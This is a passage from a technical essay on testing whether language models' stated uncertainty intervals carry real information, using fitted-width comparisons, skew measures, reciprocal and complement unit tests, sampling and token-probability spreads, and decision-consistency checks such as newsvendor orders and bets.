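The number of questions this test needs depends on how much their difficulty varies. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, where the errors had standard deviations of 5 and 15, 90% intervals that fit each question scored 22% better than the best fixed margin. About 26 test questions are enough for that gain to reach twice its standard error. With standard deviations of 8 and 12, the gain is only 5%, and about 270 test questions are needed. OPENESTIMATE's 43 salary questions would leave 21 or 22 for the second half, so the test could detect only large differences in difficulty. QuantSightBench's 1,000 questions should be enough to detect even the 5% gain.

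### Elicited widths against one fitted width

Zou and Liu made a related comparison in their November 2026 audit. They took the means and standard deviations that models stated for regression coefficients and combined them with 20 observations. In one version, they kept the model's means but replaced its standard deviations with a single value for all the coefficients, chosen to fit those observations. The table shows the prediction error on new data (lower is better). The estimates came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for New York and from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest.

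| Data | Model's own standard deviations | One fitted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| California housing, simulated prices | 0.691 | 0.708 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.846 | 0.850 |
| New York home sales, 2026 | 1.011 | 1.019 |
| California housing, real prices | 2.160 | 2.171 |

The models' own values did better every time, but only by 0.5% to 2.4%. This is weaker evidence that the widths are informative than it looks, because a value fitted to 20 observations is unreliable and changes with every sample, while the models' values stay the same. The models' values could do better just by being about the right size on average, even if the differences between coefficients carried no information.

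A constant standard deviation chosen in advance would be a better comparison, and Zou and Liu used one in a separate experiment on the diabetes data. Setting it to 0.3 for every coefficient gave an error of 0.861, which is 13% lower than the 0.989 from a standard prior that assumes nothing about the features (mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Claude's own standard deviations also reduced the error by 13%, from 0.972 to 0.846. The two experiments used different random samples, and perhaps different models' means, so the results are only roughly comparable, but they give no sign that the differences between Claude's stated widths contributed to the reduction.

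The audit also shows that stating too small a width can increase prediction error. In one test, the researchers drew the true coefficients at random, so the model's knowledge could not help. Using the model's means and standard deviations raised the prediction error by 0.095 on a logarithmic score compared with the same standard prior. Using its means with the fitted standard deviation raised the error by 0.023. This shows why a width fitted to data is safer when nobody can check the estimates, although the fitted width did slightly worse on the other benchmarks. The result isn't evidence of a habitual margin, because the model could not have known that the coefficients were random.

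### When a distribution improves an estimate

Another approach is to test whether a model's distribution adds anything useful to its point prediction. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) gives an exact criterion for this in one common use. A researcher has a small sample with human ratings and a large one with only a model's predictions, and wants to estimate something such as the effect of price on wine ratings. The predictions make the estimate more precise, and the small sample corrects their bias.

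The criterion uses an estimating score *U*, a quantity that averages zero when the estimate is right. For an average rating θ, it is simply *Y* − θ, where *Y* is the rating. Let *X* be the other known facts about a case, such as the price, *Q* the model's distribution, and *Ŷ* the point prediction taken from it. The distribution adds nothing if and only if

E[*U* | *X*, *Q*] = E[*U* | *X*, *Ŷ*],

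meaning that the expected score is the same whether one knows the whole distribution or only the point prediction. For averages and ordinary regressions, this comes down to whether the distribution helps predict *Y* itself.

Whether the width improves the estimate of the average outcome is a separate question from whether wider intervals go with larger errors. Suppose a model predicts 90 points for two groups of wines, with narrow distributions for one group and wide ones for the other. If both groups do average 90 and ratings in the second vary more, the widths are informative about the size of the errors but don't help estimate the average rating. They would help if the wines with wide distributions averaged 88. A model whose widths don't improve that estimate could therefore still beat the padded baseline.

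The width can also help indirectly, by showing how much to rely on the prediction relative to the other facts. In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues kept the average error of the predictions fixed but made some much more reliable than others, and the stated variance showed which. In the most extreme setting, half of the predictions had an error variance of 0.04 and the other half 1.96. After correcting for bias, the best guess of the outcome gives a prediction from the first half a weight of 97% and one from the second half 34%, with the rest going to the other facts. Someone who sees only point predictions can't tell the two kinds apart. The method that used the distributions was more precise than the one that used point predictions, and the gap grew with the difference in reliability. When all predictions were equally reliable, the two methods performed about the same.

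In another simulation, the stated variance indicated whether the outcome would be above or below the prediction. Using the variance also made the estimates more precise, even though it was unrelated to the size of the random error. A gain in precision from using the stated distribution is therefore evidence that the distribution contains information, but not that its width measures uncertainty.

The same paper includes two tests with a language model, GPT-5.4 nano. The first estimated the effect of price on the rating in 10,000 American wine reviews, with ratings from 80 to 99 points. The second estimated the effect of hedging expressions on politeness in 4,386 online requests, which people had rated on a 25-point scale. For each text, the researchers obtained the model's probability for every possible rating. They compared a method that used all these probabilities with methods that used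 only the mean or the most probable rating. In both tests, using all the probabilities gave the shortest confidence intervals for the estimated effect, with coverage close to the nominal level. It also gave the smallest error throughout on the wine data, and the smallest or nearly the smallest on the politeness data.

So GPT-5.4 nano's distributions contained information that its point predictions did not. It is unclear whether this applies to stated uncertainty, because Zhang and colleagues say only that they used the model to "construct" the distributions. The model may have written out the probabilities, or the researchers may have computed them from repeated answers or token probabilities, in which case they could differ from what the model would state. The method also received all 20 or 25 probabilities at once, so the gain could come from the shape of the distributions rather than their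 width. Running the same analysis with only the mean and a stated 90% interval for each text would test the width directly.

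## Are the intervals lopsided when the uncertainty is lopsided?

The direction in which an interval is skewed can be informative even when its width is not. In one simulation by Zhang and colleagues, every stated distribution had the same variance, and only the direction of its skew gave extra information about the outcome. Using the whole distributions still made the estimates more precise. A fixed margin can't carry that information because it is skewed the same way on every question or not at all, while real uncertainty is skewed upward for a train's delay and downward for the share of homes with electricity.

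### Measuring the lean

Interval skew compares the two sides of an interval with bounds *l* and *u* around the median *m*:

skew = (*u* + *l* − 2*m*) / (*u* − *l*).

It is 0 when both sides are equally long, positive when the upper side is longer and negative when the lower side is longer. The logarithmic version uses log *l*, log *m* and log *u*, and is 0 when both bounds are the same factor away from the median.

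| Interval | Median | Skew | Skew on logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 120 | 100 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 80 to 125 | 100 | 5/45 = 0.11 | 0 |

A padding rule could produce either interval, so a search for padding has to check both scales. If a rule multiplies and divides the estimate by a factor *r*, the ordinary skew is always (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1), so an interval can lean strongly upward just because it is wide. The skew is 0.02 for a factor of 1.05, 0.33 for 2 and 0.82 for 10.

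The formula goes back to Groeneveld and Meeden in 1984. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, apply it to intervals that pool the results of several medical studies. One standard method extends its interval equally far above and below the central estimate, so the skew is always zero. For seven trials of steroids in hospitalized COVID-19 patients, that method gave a chance of about 9% that a future trial would find either no benefit or harm. The most complete version of Kronthaler and Held's own method, which allows the interval to be asymmetric depending on the data, gave 26%, though part of the difference comes from its interval being wider.

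A distribution can be more lopsided in its tails than in its middle. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) therefore computes the same ratio from the quartiles and adds a separate measure for the tails. Neither number describes a distribution with two peaks, such as one for the damages a company will pay in a lawsuit it could win or lose. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) allows for such shapes in models' own distributions by estimating each quantile separately.

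### Where an honest interval leans

The most common reason for lopsided uncertainty is a limit on the possible values. If a forecaster expects two cases of a rare disease, the count could be eight but can't be below zero. A percentage near 0 has more room to rise than to fall, and the reverse is true near 100. Prices can triple but can't fall by more than 100%. Trains rarely leave early but sometimes leave hours late. For a total that can only rise, barring corrections, such as confirmed deaths in a disaster, the lower bound should be close to the current figure.

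Knowledge about causes can also make an interval lopsided. *Identification of Asymmetric Prediction Intervals through Causal Forces* (2001) studied series whose recent trend ran against the direction in which known causes should push them. The forecast errors were in the direction of the causes 81% of the time, and 89% of the time at a horizon of six years. Errors around a correct median fall on each side half the time, so these forecasts were off-centre. The paper therefore suggests shifting the whole interval, which differs from lengthening one side.

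A symmetric interval is often correct. Incomes are skewed across people, but the uncertainty in a large survey's estimate of *average* income is nearly symmetric, because the errors of many respondents partly cancel. A symmetric interval counts against a model only on questions where a well-informed forecaster would give a lopsided one.

### Five tests

| What to check | If the model pads | If the interval expresses a belief |
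|---|---|---|
| Share of exactly symmetric intervals | Nearly all are symmetric on one of the two scales | The share depends on the kind of question |
| Direction of large errors | Unrelated to the lean | Mostly on the longer side |
| Misses above and below | Uneven when the quantity is skewed | About equal |
| One-sided evidence | Both bounds move, or neither does | Mainly the relevant bound moves |
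| Restated question | The two answers conflict | The bounds convert correctly |

Counting symmetric intervals is the easiest test, but rounding can make lopsided intervals look symmetric. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest ten writes "80 to 120" for any interval that starts between 75 and 85 and ends between 115 and 125. With a median of 100, the skew before rounding could be anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25. The count is more reliable when each side of the interval is many rounding steps long, or when the prompt asks for an extra digit.

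The second test, on the direction of errors, can mislead. When an interval leans upward, the truth need not fall above the estimate more often than below it. If the estimate is a correct median, the truth falls above it half the time, however lopsided the distribution is. For example, the start-up from the earlier scoring example has revenue with a median of 100 and a 90% interval of 44 to 228. Its revenue has a 50% chance of exceeding the median, a 69% chance of exceeding the most likely value (78), and a 40% chance of exceeding the mean (113). If a model gave the mean as its "best guess", its intervals would seem to lean the wrong way even if its beliefs were perfect.

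The direction of large errors does reflect the skew. In the same example, 79% of errors larger than 56 in either direction are overshoots. The test should therefore use only errors larger than the shorter side of the interval and compare their direction with the sign of the skew.

Raw agreement is still misleading if most surprises go the same way. Suppose the truth lies above the estimate in 70 of 100 large errors. A model that leans upward on every question agrees with 70 of them without knowing anything about the individual cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

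(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which gives this model zero. A model that leans upward on 70 questions and downward on 30 would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it actually agrees on 80%, its kappa is 0.22/0.42, or 0.52. Kronthaler and Held used kappa to check whether their intervals leaned the same way as the study results that went into them. Comparing the lean with later errors is a harder test, because the forecaster can't see those in advance.

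If the bounds are the 5% and 95% quantiles, outcomes should fall above the interval as often as below it. In the start-up example, a symmetric interval of the same width missed almost only on the upper side, which made its expected score 17% worse. But uneven misses don't prove that the shape is wrong, because they also occur when estimates are systematically too low or when a single shock, such as a jump in energy prices, affects many questions at once. Equal totals can also hide opposite faults, such as too many misses above the interval on prices and too many below it on attendance.

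For the fourth test, suppose a model's forecast for the rent of a certain flat is a normal curve centred on 1,000 euros, with a 90% interval of 836 to 1,164. The prompt then includes a new law that caps such rents at 1,100. Landlords who would have charged more now charge exactly 1,100, so the upper bound should fall to 1,100 while the median and the lower bound stay the same. This changes the skew from 0 to −0.24. A model that pads might lower its estimate to 980 and keep its margin of 16%, which gives 819 to 1,141. That range still includes rents above the cap, and its lower bound has fallen even though the cap doesn't affect low rents.

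The right response depends on the evidence. If the model is instead told that the rent *turned out* to be below 1,100, all three numbers should fall, to about 827, 980 and 1,084, because the high values are ruled out and the remaining ones become more probable. Moving only one bound would then be a small mistake.

A model could also pass the test by copying the cap into its answer. *LLM-Prior* (2025) reports an experiment in which the prompt described the waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser as clustering around 55 and 80 minutes. The model returned a distribution with peaks at 55.0 and 80.0. It can evidently turn a described shape into numbers, but the prompt had already given it the shape. A test could rule out copying by using evidence that contains no number, such as news that the flat's heating is broken. A cap in a different city would be a useful control, since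 it shouldn't affect the answer.

### Miles per gallon and gallons per mile

In the last test, a model gets the same question in two forms, in separate conversations. Suppose it predicts that a car will get a median of 25 miles per gallon on a trip, with a 90% interval of 20 to 30. Fuel use in gallons per 100 miles is 100 divided by the mileage, so the median becomes 4 gallons. The bounds swap places because the lowest mileage means the highest fuel use. The correct interval is 100/30 to 100/20, or 3.33 to 5 gallons, and its skew is 0.2 instead of 0.

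A model that always adds and subtracts 20% would say 3.2 to 4.8 gallons. That converts back to 20.8 to 31.3 miles per gallon, which contradicts its first answer of 20 to 30. Rounding could hide a difference this small, so it helps to ask about something more uncertain, such as the mileage of an old pickup truck with an unknown load. With a margin of 50%, the first answer is 12.5 to 37.5 miles per gallon, which converts to 2.7 to 8 gallons per 100 miles. Applying the same margin directly to 4 gallons gives 2 to 6.

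A model can pass this test by always dividing and multiplying its estimate by 1.25, even if the resulting interval doesn't reflect what it believes about the uncertainty. An estimate of 25 miles per gallon becomes 20 to 31.25, and the equivalent estimate of 4 gallons per 100 miles becomes 3.2 to 5, which converts to exactly the same interval. Asking about both a percentage and its complement exposes this kind of rule. If a model estimates that 18% of trains will be late and uses a factor of 1.2, its interval is 15% to 21.6%. For the 82% of trains on time, the same factor gives 68.3% to 98.4%, which means that between 1.6% and 31.7% are late. This second interval for late trains is more than four times as wide as the first.

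A rule that adds and subtracts five percentage points instead passes the complement test and fails the reciprocal one. A model that passes both tests therefore can't be using either kind of rule alone, but it may have learned to add and subtract points for shares and to multiply and divide by a factor for ratios.

A model that reports its estimates accurately can still fail this test if the question is badly worded. The prompt has to ask for a median because, as with logarithms, quantiles can be converted directly between the two units but means can't. The question should also be about one car on one trip. A fleet's average miles per gallon is not the reciprocal of its average gallons per mile, because inefficient cars count more in the second average.

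### Central banks and professional forecasters

Economists have checked whether the skew people state in their forecasts predicts anything, and the results are a reason not to expect too much from models. The Bank of England and Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, published inflation forecasts with a "balance of risks", their judgment of whether a surprise was more likely to be upward or downward. This judgment could have a specific reason. In 1997, for example, many British savers received windfalls when their building societies became banks. The Bank of England assumed that they would spend only a small part in the first year, but thought spending was much more likely to be above that assumption than below it.

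Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2011), in *How informative are central bank assessments of macroeconomic risks?*, tested whether inflation exceeded the central forecast when the banks saw upward risks. They found no robust evidence of a connection for either bank. The sign of the error is a fair test here because both banks used the most likely value as their central forecast. One explanation the paper considers is that a central bank that fears high inflation can raise interest rates and so prevent it. This explanation rarely applies to language models, because their forecasts rarely affect the outcome.

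A stated skew can also be in the right direction but too small. According to *Calibrating GDP fan charts using probit models* (2019), an OECD working paper, the Bank of England's charts for economic growth were skewed too little even when its committee had correctly foreseen the nature of the risks. In that case, a test of direction would find information that a test of size might miss, much as intervals that are too narrow can still rank questions correctly by uncertainty.

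Skew is also hard to measure from a few numbers. The European Central Bank asks professional forecasters to spread probabilities over fixed ranges of inflation, and on average they use nearly six of these ranges. In *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, Vansteenberghe (2024) considers the skew computed from such answers too noisy to interpret on its own, so he counts it only when it is upward and the forecaster's median is above the inflation target, or downward and the median is below. This may give a cleaner signal of risk, but using it to test whether skew adds anything to the point estimate would be circular. Vansteenberghe also cites Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, who found that shifts in the skew of surveyed inflation expectations were informative about later inflation and output. Researchers have an advantage with a language model because they can ask it the same question fifty times and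 average out the noise.

### What is known about models

A literature search turned up no large test of skew in the intervals that language models state, and no count of how many are symmetric, even though some of the data already exist. Qin and Andriushchenko asked eleven models for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound on 1,000 questions, which is all the data the first three tests need. They report neither the skew nor how many misses fell on each side. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals missed 209 of the true values, so if the questions were independent, a split more uneven than about 119 to 90 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

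FermiEval, the benchmark in *LLMs are Overconfident*, is less suitable for measuring skew because its answers are whole powers of ten. An interval from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ around an estimate of 10¹³ has a skew of 0 on a logarithmic scale and 0.82 on the ordinary scale. When the bounds are only two powers of ten apart, the logarithmic skew can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the interval can't show a slight lean.

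The OPENESTIMATE benchmark by Renda and colleagues has the most material on shape. The models it tested described their uncertainty with a normal, lognormal or beta distribution (a beta describes quantities between 0 and 1). The prompts in the paper's appendix offer only these three, though the researchers suggest that the models chose them because they are common in the benchmark's subjects. Two of the three prompt versions also explain which kind of variable each distribution suits, for example lognormal for prices, sizes and counts. Choosing the lognormal for a price therefore shows that the model followed the instructions, and is little evidence of what it knows about the particular case.

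Choosing among the three forms also leaves a model almost no room to express what it knows about skew. Each form has only two parameters, so the median and the width determine the skew. A normal distribution always has a skew of 0, a lognormal always has a skew of 0 on a log scale, and a beta's skew follows from its centre and width. Counting symmetric intervals would therefore make every normal or lognormal answer look like padding, even if the model had thought hard about the question.

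A prompt that asks for five quantiles lets a model give a distribution of any shape, but the worked examples in this prompt show the model which shape to use for each kind of quantity.

| Example in the prompt | 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles | Skew of the outer bounds | Skew on logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average summer temperature (normal) | 22, 24, 26, 28, 30 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Average home price (lognormal) | 280, 350, 420, 520, 680 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
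| Share of customers who complete a purchase (beta) | 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.74, 0.80 | −0.04 | −0.13 |

The quantiles in the temperature example don't fit a normal distribution. A normal curve with quartiles of 24 and 28 has its 5% and 95% quantiles at 21.1 and 30.9, but the example puts them at 22 and 30. A model that imitates the example's even spacing will state tails that are too short.

Another example gives a bad reason for its skew. In the version of the prompt that asks for a mean and a standard deviation, the example uses a lognormal for the average revenue of small businesses in a region, partly because some businesses earn far more than the median. That is variation between individual businesses, which the same prompt tells models to leave out when they express their uncertainty about the average. A model that learns from the example may state a lopsided interval when its uncertainty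 is nearly symmetric.

Renda and colleagues also checked how often the true value fell into each quarter of the stated distributions. For all the models, it fell into the lowest quarter more than 25% of the time. On the company questions, it also fell into the highest quarter more than 25% of the time. At least three faults could contribute to this pattern.

| Fault | Truth in the lowest quarter | Truth in the highest quarter |
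|---|---|---|
| Estimates too high by 0.3 standard deviations | 35% | 16% |
| Distributions half as wide as they should be | 37% | 37% |
| Symmetric uncertainty stated as a lognormal | 29% | 21% |

The last row uses the prompt's revenue example, with a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 150, and assumes that the median and the distance between the quartiles are right. It is the only row in which the stated skew is wrong. The share of true values below the stated median would help distinguish the first fault from the last. It should be about 62% if the estimates are too high by the amount in the first row, and 50% if only the shape is wrong. Renda and colleagues interpret the pattern as overestimation, the simplest explanation, but small samples limit the conclusions. With 43 salary questions, a standard test would reject the expected 25% only if the lowest quarter contained at least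 roughly 40% of the true values.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found the opposite bias on health questions. It used the same American survey as OPENESTIMATE, and its models guessed far too low on percentage questions. The paper attributes this to the models assuming that conditions are rare. But they can't always assume this, because for conditions that affect more than half of people, their estimates were closer to the truth than a constant guess of 50% in 57.8% of cases, which is only possible when the estimate is above 50%. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, so the direction of the errors probably depends on what the question asks for. If so, applying a single correction to all of a model's upper bounds would help on some questions and hurt on others.

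Skew in such data is best measured from the intervals as the models stated them, because the recalibration in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* replaces each one with a symmetric interval around the estimate. Other methods, such as *Skew-adaptive conformal prediction* (2026), let the two sides differ in length.

GPT-5.1's forecast for Montreal is still the best published example of a skewed interval with a stated reason. Its range of 4.52 to 4.96 million around 4.76 million has a skew of −0.09, or −0.11 on logarithms. Neither kind of padding would produce that skew. A margin of 5%, rounded to the nearest 10,000 people, would give 4.52 and 5.00 million, which matches the lower bound but not the upper one. The skew also fits the two scenarios in the forecast's explanation.

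The model may still have taken one bound from each scenario without estimating how likely the population was to fall outside those bounds. In that case the lean reflects information the model has about Montreal, but the bounds aren't quantiles. Researchers could run the test with one-sided evidence on this question. For example, news of stricter immigration rules should mainly lower the upper bound.

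## Does the model hold a wider distribution than the one it states?

An interval can be too narrow because the model gives extreme values little probability, or because the model gives them more probability than its stated bounds reflect. To tell which, researchers need to get a distribution from the model without asking for an interval, and they can do this in three ways.

The simplest method is to ask the model for a single number many times. If it answers the Montreal question in a hundred fresh conversations, the range left after dropping the five lowest and five highest answers is a 90% interval of its sampled distribution. This measures how much the answer varies between runs, including any variation that comes from the reasoning before it.

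Token probabilities can give similar information without asking the model repeatedly. Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and some companies disclose the highest of these probabilities. If the answer is a whole number that fits in one token, the probabilities show how often the model would give each answer. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) uses the average of every number the model might have written, weighted by probability, as the forecast. But these probabilities describe only what the model would write at that moment, either without reasoning or after one particular chain of reasoning.

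A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A probe trained to predict the model's own sampled answers estimates the distribution of those answers, while one trained to predict true values learns from outside information. Yamin and colleagues point out that this outside information makes it harder to interpret the probe's output as the model's own belief.

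### Spread is not automatically uncertainty

A model whose median is 4.76 million should give that number every time someone asks for its median, however unsure it is. The spread of repeated answers also depends on the temperature, which the user can set. Suppose the token probabilities are 20% for 90, 60% for 100 and 20% for 110. At a temperature of 1, the answers have a standard deviation of 6.3. At 0.5 it is 4.3, at 2 it is 7.3, and at 0 there is no spread, although the model's knowledge is the same in each case.

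Models trained to follow instructions are also bad at varying their answers on request. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to pick one option with 70% probability and another with 30%, and it picked the first in all 200 attempts. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of attempts. That 78% can't be a degree of confidence, because the request had no single correct answer.

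GPT-4o could nevertheless describe the distributions it failed to sample. Jang and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Across five tasks, the average error was 0.52 for samples and 0.03 for descriptions. The prompts stated the target, so a good description may be little more than copying. A comparison with American opinion surveys is more convincing. GPT-4o's average error was 0.22 when it described how people answered, compared with 0.46 when it answered in the roles of 100 different respondents. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that most general-purpose models describe human responses more accurately than they simulate them, though models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do the reverse.

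Token probabilities have the same fault, because the samples come from them. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small Qwen model to toss a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Training aimed at this problem reduced that probability to 0.041, but the best method without training removed only 19% of the model's sampling error.

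Instruction training seems to make sampling worse. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, a model whose developers have released every training stage, and found that its error was 0.24 after pretraining and rose at each of three later stages, reaching 0.44. In theory, pretraining should do better because it uses the logarithmic score on each next token. That score is proper, which means the model does best by giving every continuation its real frequency. But the model learns frequencies in text, so if most web pages repeat an outdated population figure, a well-trained model will give that figure a high probability.

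In all these experiments, researchers asked models for random draws or for the views of a population, so the results don't prove that the spread of a model's estimates is meaningless. But researchers have to check that spread against the estimates' errors, as they do with stated widths.

### Reading the spread from activations

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, from March 2026, tested whether the spread of a model's answers can be predicted from its activations. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, series of numbers such as noisy waves, and sampled 100 values for the next number in each. They trained a probe to predict seven quantiles of those samples from the activations at the end of the series, before the model had written a digit. The probe estimated the order of magnitude separately from the digits, because otherwise the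 largest numbers would have dominated its training.

The probe worked well on the kind of series it was trained on. Its 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's samples, and its 95% intervals contained 95% to 96%. It also closely predicted the median and the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles. It was less reliable on real-world series, where its 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the samples when its training included other series from the same datasets, 82.1% when those datasets were new to it, and 67.7% when it had trained only on synthetic series.

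These percentages are shares of the model's own samples, so they don't show how often the intervals contained the true next value. If Llama-2 always continued a series with a number between 99 and 101, the probe's intervals could contain every sample even when the true value was 150. The researchers compared only point predictions with the truth, and the probe's median was about as accurate as the median of the samples. The study shows that a model's activations can contain information about the spread of its answers before it starts writing, but the researchers didn't ask Llama-2 to state an interval, so the study doesn't show that a stated interval leaves out any of that spread.

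### Token probabilities against stated intervals

*LLMs are Overconfident* compares stated intervals with another distribution, the token probabilities of GPT-4o mini. For each Fermi question, the researchers asked for only the exponent and read the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They then built intervals from the range that the most probable exponents span.

| Nominal level | Coverage from token probabilities | Interval score from token probabilities | Interval score of stated intervals |
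|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 33.3 | 27.9 |
| 95% | 89% | 52.7 | 55.6 |
| 99% | 90% | 191.0 | 237.6 |

Coverage was far higher than for the stated intervals, which contained about six in ten answers at every level, but the interval score was worse at the 90% level.

This seems to be because the token intervals missed less often but by much more. At the 99% level, each power of ten by which an interval misses adds 200 points to the score. Even if the token intervals were 20 powers of ten wide on average, the 10% that missed must have been off by more than eight powers of ten on average to produce a score of 191. For the stated intervals, the same calculation gives an average miss of at most 3.3 powers of ten. One possible cause is that some answers in FermiEval are smaller than 1 and so have negative exponents, and many models write the minus sign as a separate token. A method that reads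 only the first token would then give no probability to the correct answer.

The comparison is also uneven because the prompt for stated intervals allowed some brief reasoning, while the token probabilities describe an answer given without any. The token distribution could be wider just because the model had not worked on the question. For example, someone asked how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania will be less sure before estimating the state's area than afterwards.

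Greater width alone can also explain higher coverage. When the researchers widened all the stated intervals by one fixed amount, chosen on other questions, these intervals scored better than the token intervals at every level. Token probabilities can give intervals that are far too narrow, as GPT-4o's did in the study of correlations described earlier.

### The perception tunnel

To explain the low coverage, the same paper proposes that a model has a reasonable distribution *F* for the answer but, in each query, treats a random slice of it as the whole distribution. The slice contains a share β of the total probability. The paper calls this the "perception tunnel".

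The slice starts at a level *I*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 − β, and ends at *I* + β. If β is 0.65, one query might use everything between the 10% and 75% quantiles of *F*, and the next everything between the 30% and 95% quantiles. The model then leaves out a share α/2 of the slice at each end, so its bounds satisfy

*F*(*l*) = *I* + αβ/2 and *F*(*u*) = *I* + β(1 − α/2).

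Subtracting the first from the second gives the probability inside the interval, which is β(1 − α). If the true values really follow *F*, this is also the coverage. (The paper's appendix prints (1 − α)/β instead, which must be a slip, because coverage would then be higher than the nominal level.)

Dividing GPT-4o mini's stated coverage by the nominal level gives an estimate of β at each of the three levels: 0.63/0.90 = 0.70, 0.59/0.95 = 0.62 and 0.64/0.99 = 0.65. Given the sampling error, one value of β could fit all three. But a constant coverage of 62%, regardless of the level requested, fits the results at least as well.

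A more surprising result is that many of these narrow intervals together reveal the full distribution. The proof takes two lines:

1. Because *I* is uniform, *F*(*l*) is uniform between αβ/2 and αβ/2 + (1 − β).
2. Its α/2 quantile is therefore αβ/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2, so the α/2 quantile of the lower bounds is the α/2 quantile of *F*.

The same argument applies to the upper bounds. To get a correct 90% interval, a researcher would ask the same question many times, then set the lower end at the value that 5% of the stated lower bounds fall below and the upper end at the value that 5% of the stated upper bounds exceed. The researcher doesn't need to know β to do this. A 99% interval takes hundreds of queries, because only one stated lower bound in 200 should fall below the correct lower end.

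If the hypothesis is right, the bounds should move a lot between repeats, which is easy to test. Suppose *F* is a normal curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and β is 0.65. The model's 90% interval could then fall anywhere from about 82–103 to about 97–118, and its median would move between 95 and 105. *LLMs are Overconfident* doesn't report whether GPT-4o mini's bounds behave like this.

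An experiment by Bahaj and colleagues gives a rough indication. Taking the outermost bounds of three answers raised average coverage on financial questions from 18% to 34%. If the answers were random slices, as the tunnel hypothesis holds, the highest would start on average (1 − β)/2 above the lowest, and coverage should rise by that amount. At the nominal levels in that experiment, this predicts coverage of 53% to 59%. The bounds therefore moved much less than the hypothesis requires, unless the full distribution was itself badly off.

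A model that answers after a single chain of reasoning may leave out uncertainty that other chains would have revealed. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about a yes-or-no question several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each chain of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the chains.

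If numerical estimates vary in the same way, and a model states only the half of the variance that remains after its reasoning, normal curves imply 66% coverage at the 90% level. That is close to GPT-4o mini's result, but coverage at the 99% level would be 86%, far from the observed 64%. Pooling would also go wrong in this case, because the proof depends on the slices being uniform. The supposed 90% interval would really be a 98% interval.

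Alternatively, the model may simply reproduce the narrow, informative ranges that people usually write, which wouldn't require a hidden distribution. Qin and Andriushchenko take models' unprompted use of ranges as a sign that they naturally express uncertainty this way, but a model that had copied the habit from people would also offer ranges unprompted. If the model is copying, its bounds should vary across repeated answers only as much as its point estimate does, and pooling them should not give good coverage. Asking a few hundred questions fifty times each would be enough for a useful comparison of the two explanations.

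### Orders, bets and refusals

The evidence for a hidden distribution would be stronger if the distribution affected the model's decisions. Some decisions depend on a single quantile. Suppose a shop buys newspapers for 2.50 and sells them for 10, and unsold copies are worthless. Ordering one more copy pays off as long as the chance of selling it is above 25%, so the best order is the 75% quantile of demand. In general, the best order satisfies *F*(order) = (*p* − *c*)/*p*, where *p* is the price, *c* is the cost and *F* is the cumulative distribution function of demand. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) includes this rule in the prompt in one of its experiments. A researcher could ask a model for the 75% quantile of demand in one conversation and for an order in another, and the two numbers should match.

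A mismatch could also mean that the model is bad at ordering. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, so the best order was 225 for a high-margin product and 75 for a low-margin one. GPT-4 ordered 184 and 171 on average. The high-margin order should have been 150 larger than the low-margin one, but for all six models tested, all now old, it was at most 26 larger. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), however, found that models' orders clustered near the optimum. A test of stated quantiles should therefore include some questions where the prompt gives the demand distribution, to check whether the model can turn a distribution into an order.

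*AutoElicit* (2024) found a different kind of mismatch in GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers asked the model to state distributions for the coefficients of a regression, then separately asked it to predict outcomes for random inputs and worked out which coefficients those predictions implied. On five medical datasets, the stated and implied distributions differed by 0.15 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (maximally different). The implied coefficients were often centred near zero, as they would be if the model had little information about the subject. The researchers suspect that the stated distributions summarised the model's information better, and that the model failed to use this information when predicting. A mismatch between the two therefore doesn't show that the stated distributions are the inaccurate ones.

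Models have contradicted themselves more when betting. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models how likely future events were, then let them bet at Metaculus odds. In every setting, each model bet on the side its own estimate favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Most of the models had bet sensibly on a fair coin, so they understood the task. Even if the models adjusted their estimates after seeing the market odds, that wouldn't explain the reversals. A model that estimates 60% and sees a market price of 30% may lower its estimate to 40%, but it should still bet that the event will happen because 40% is above the market price.

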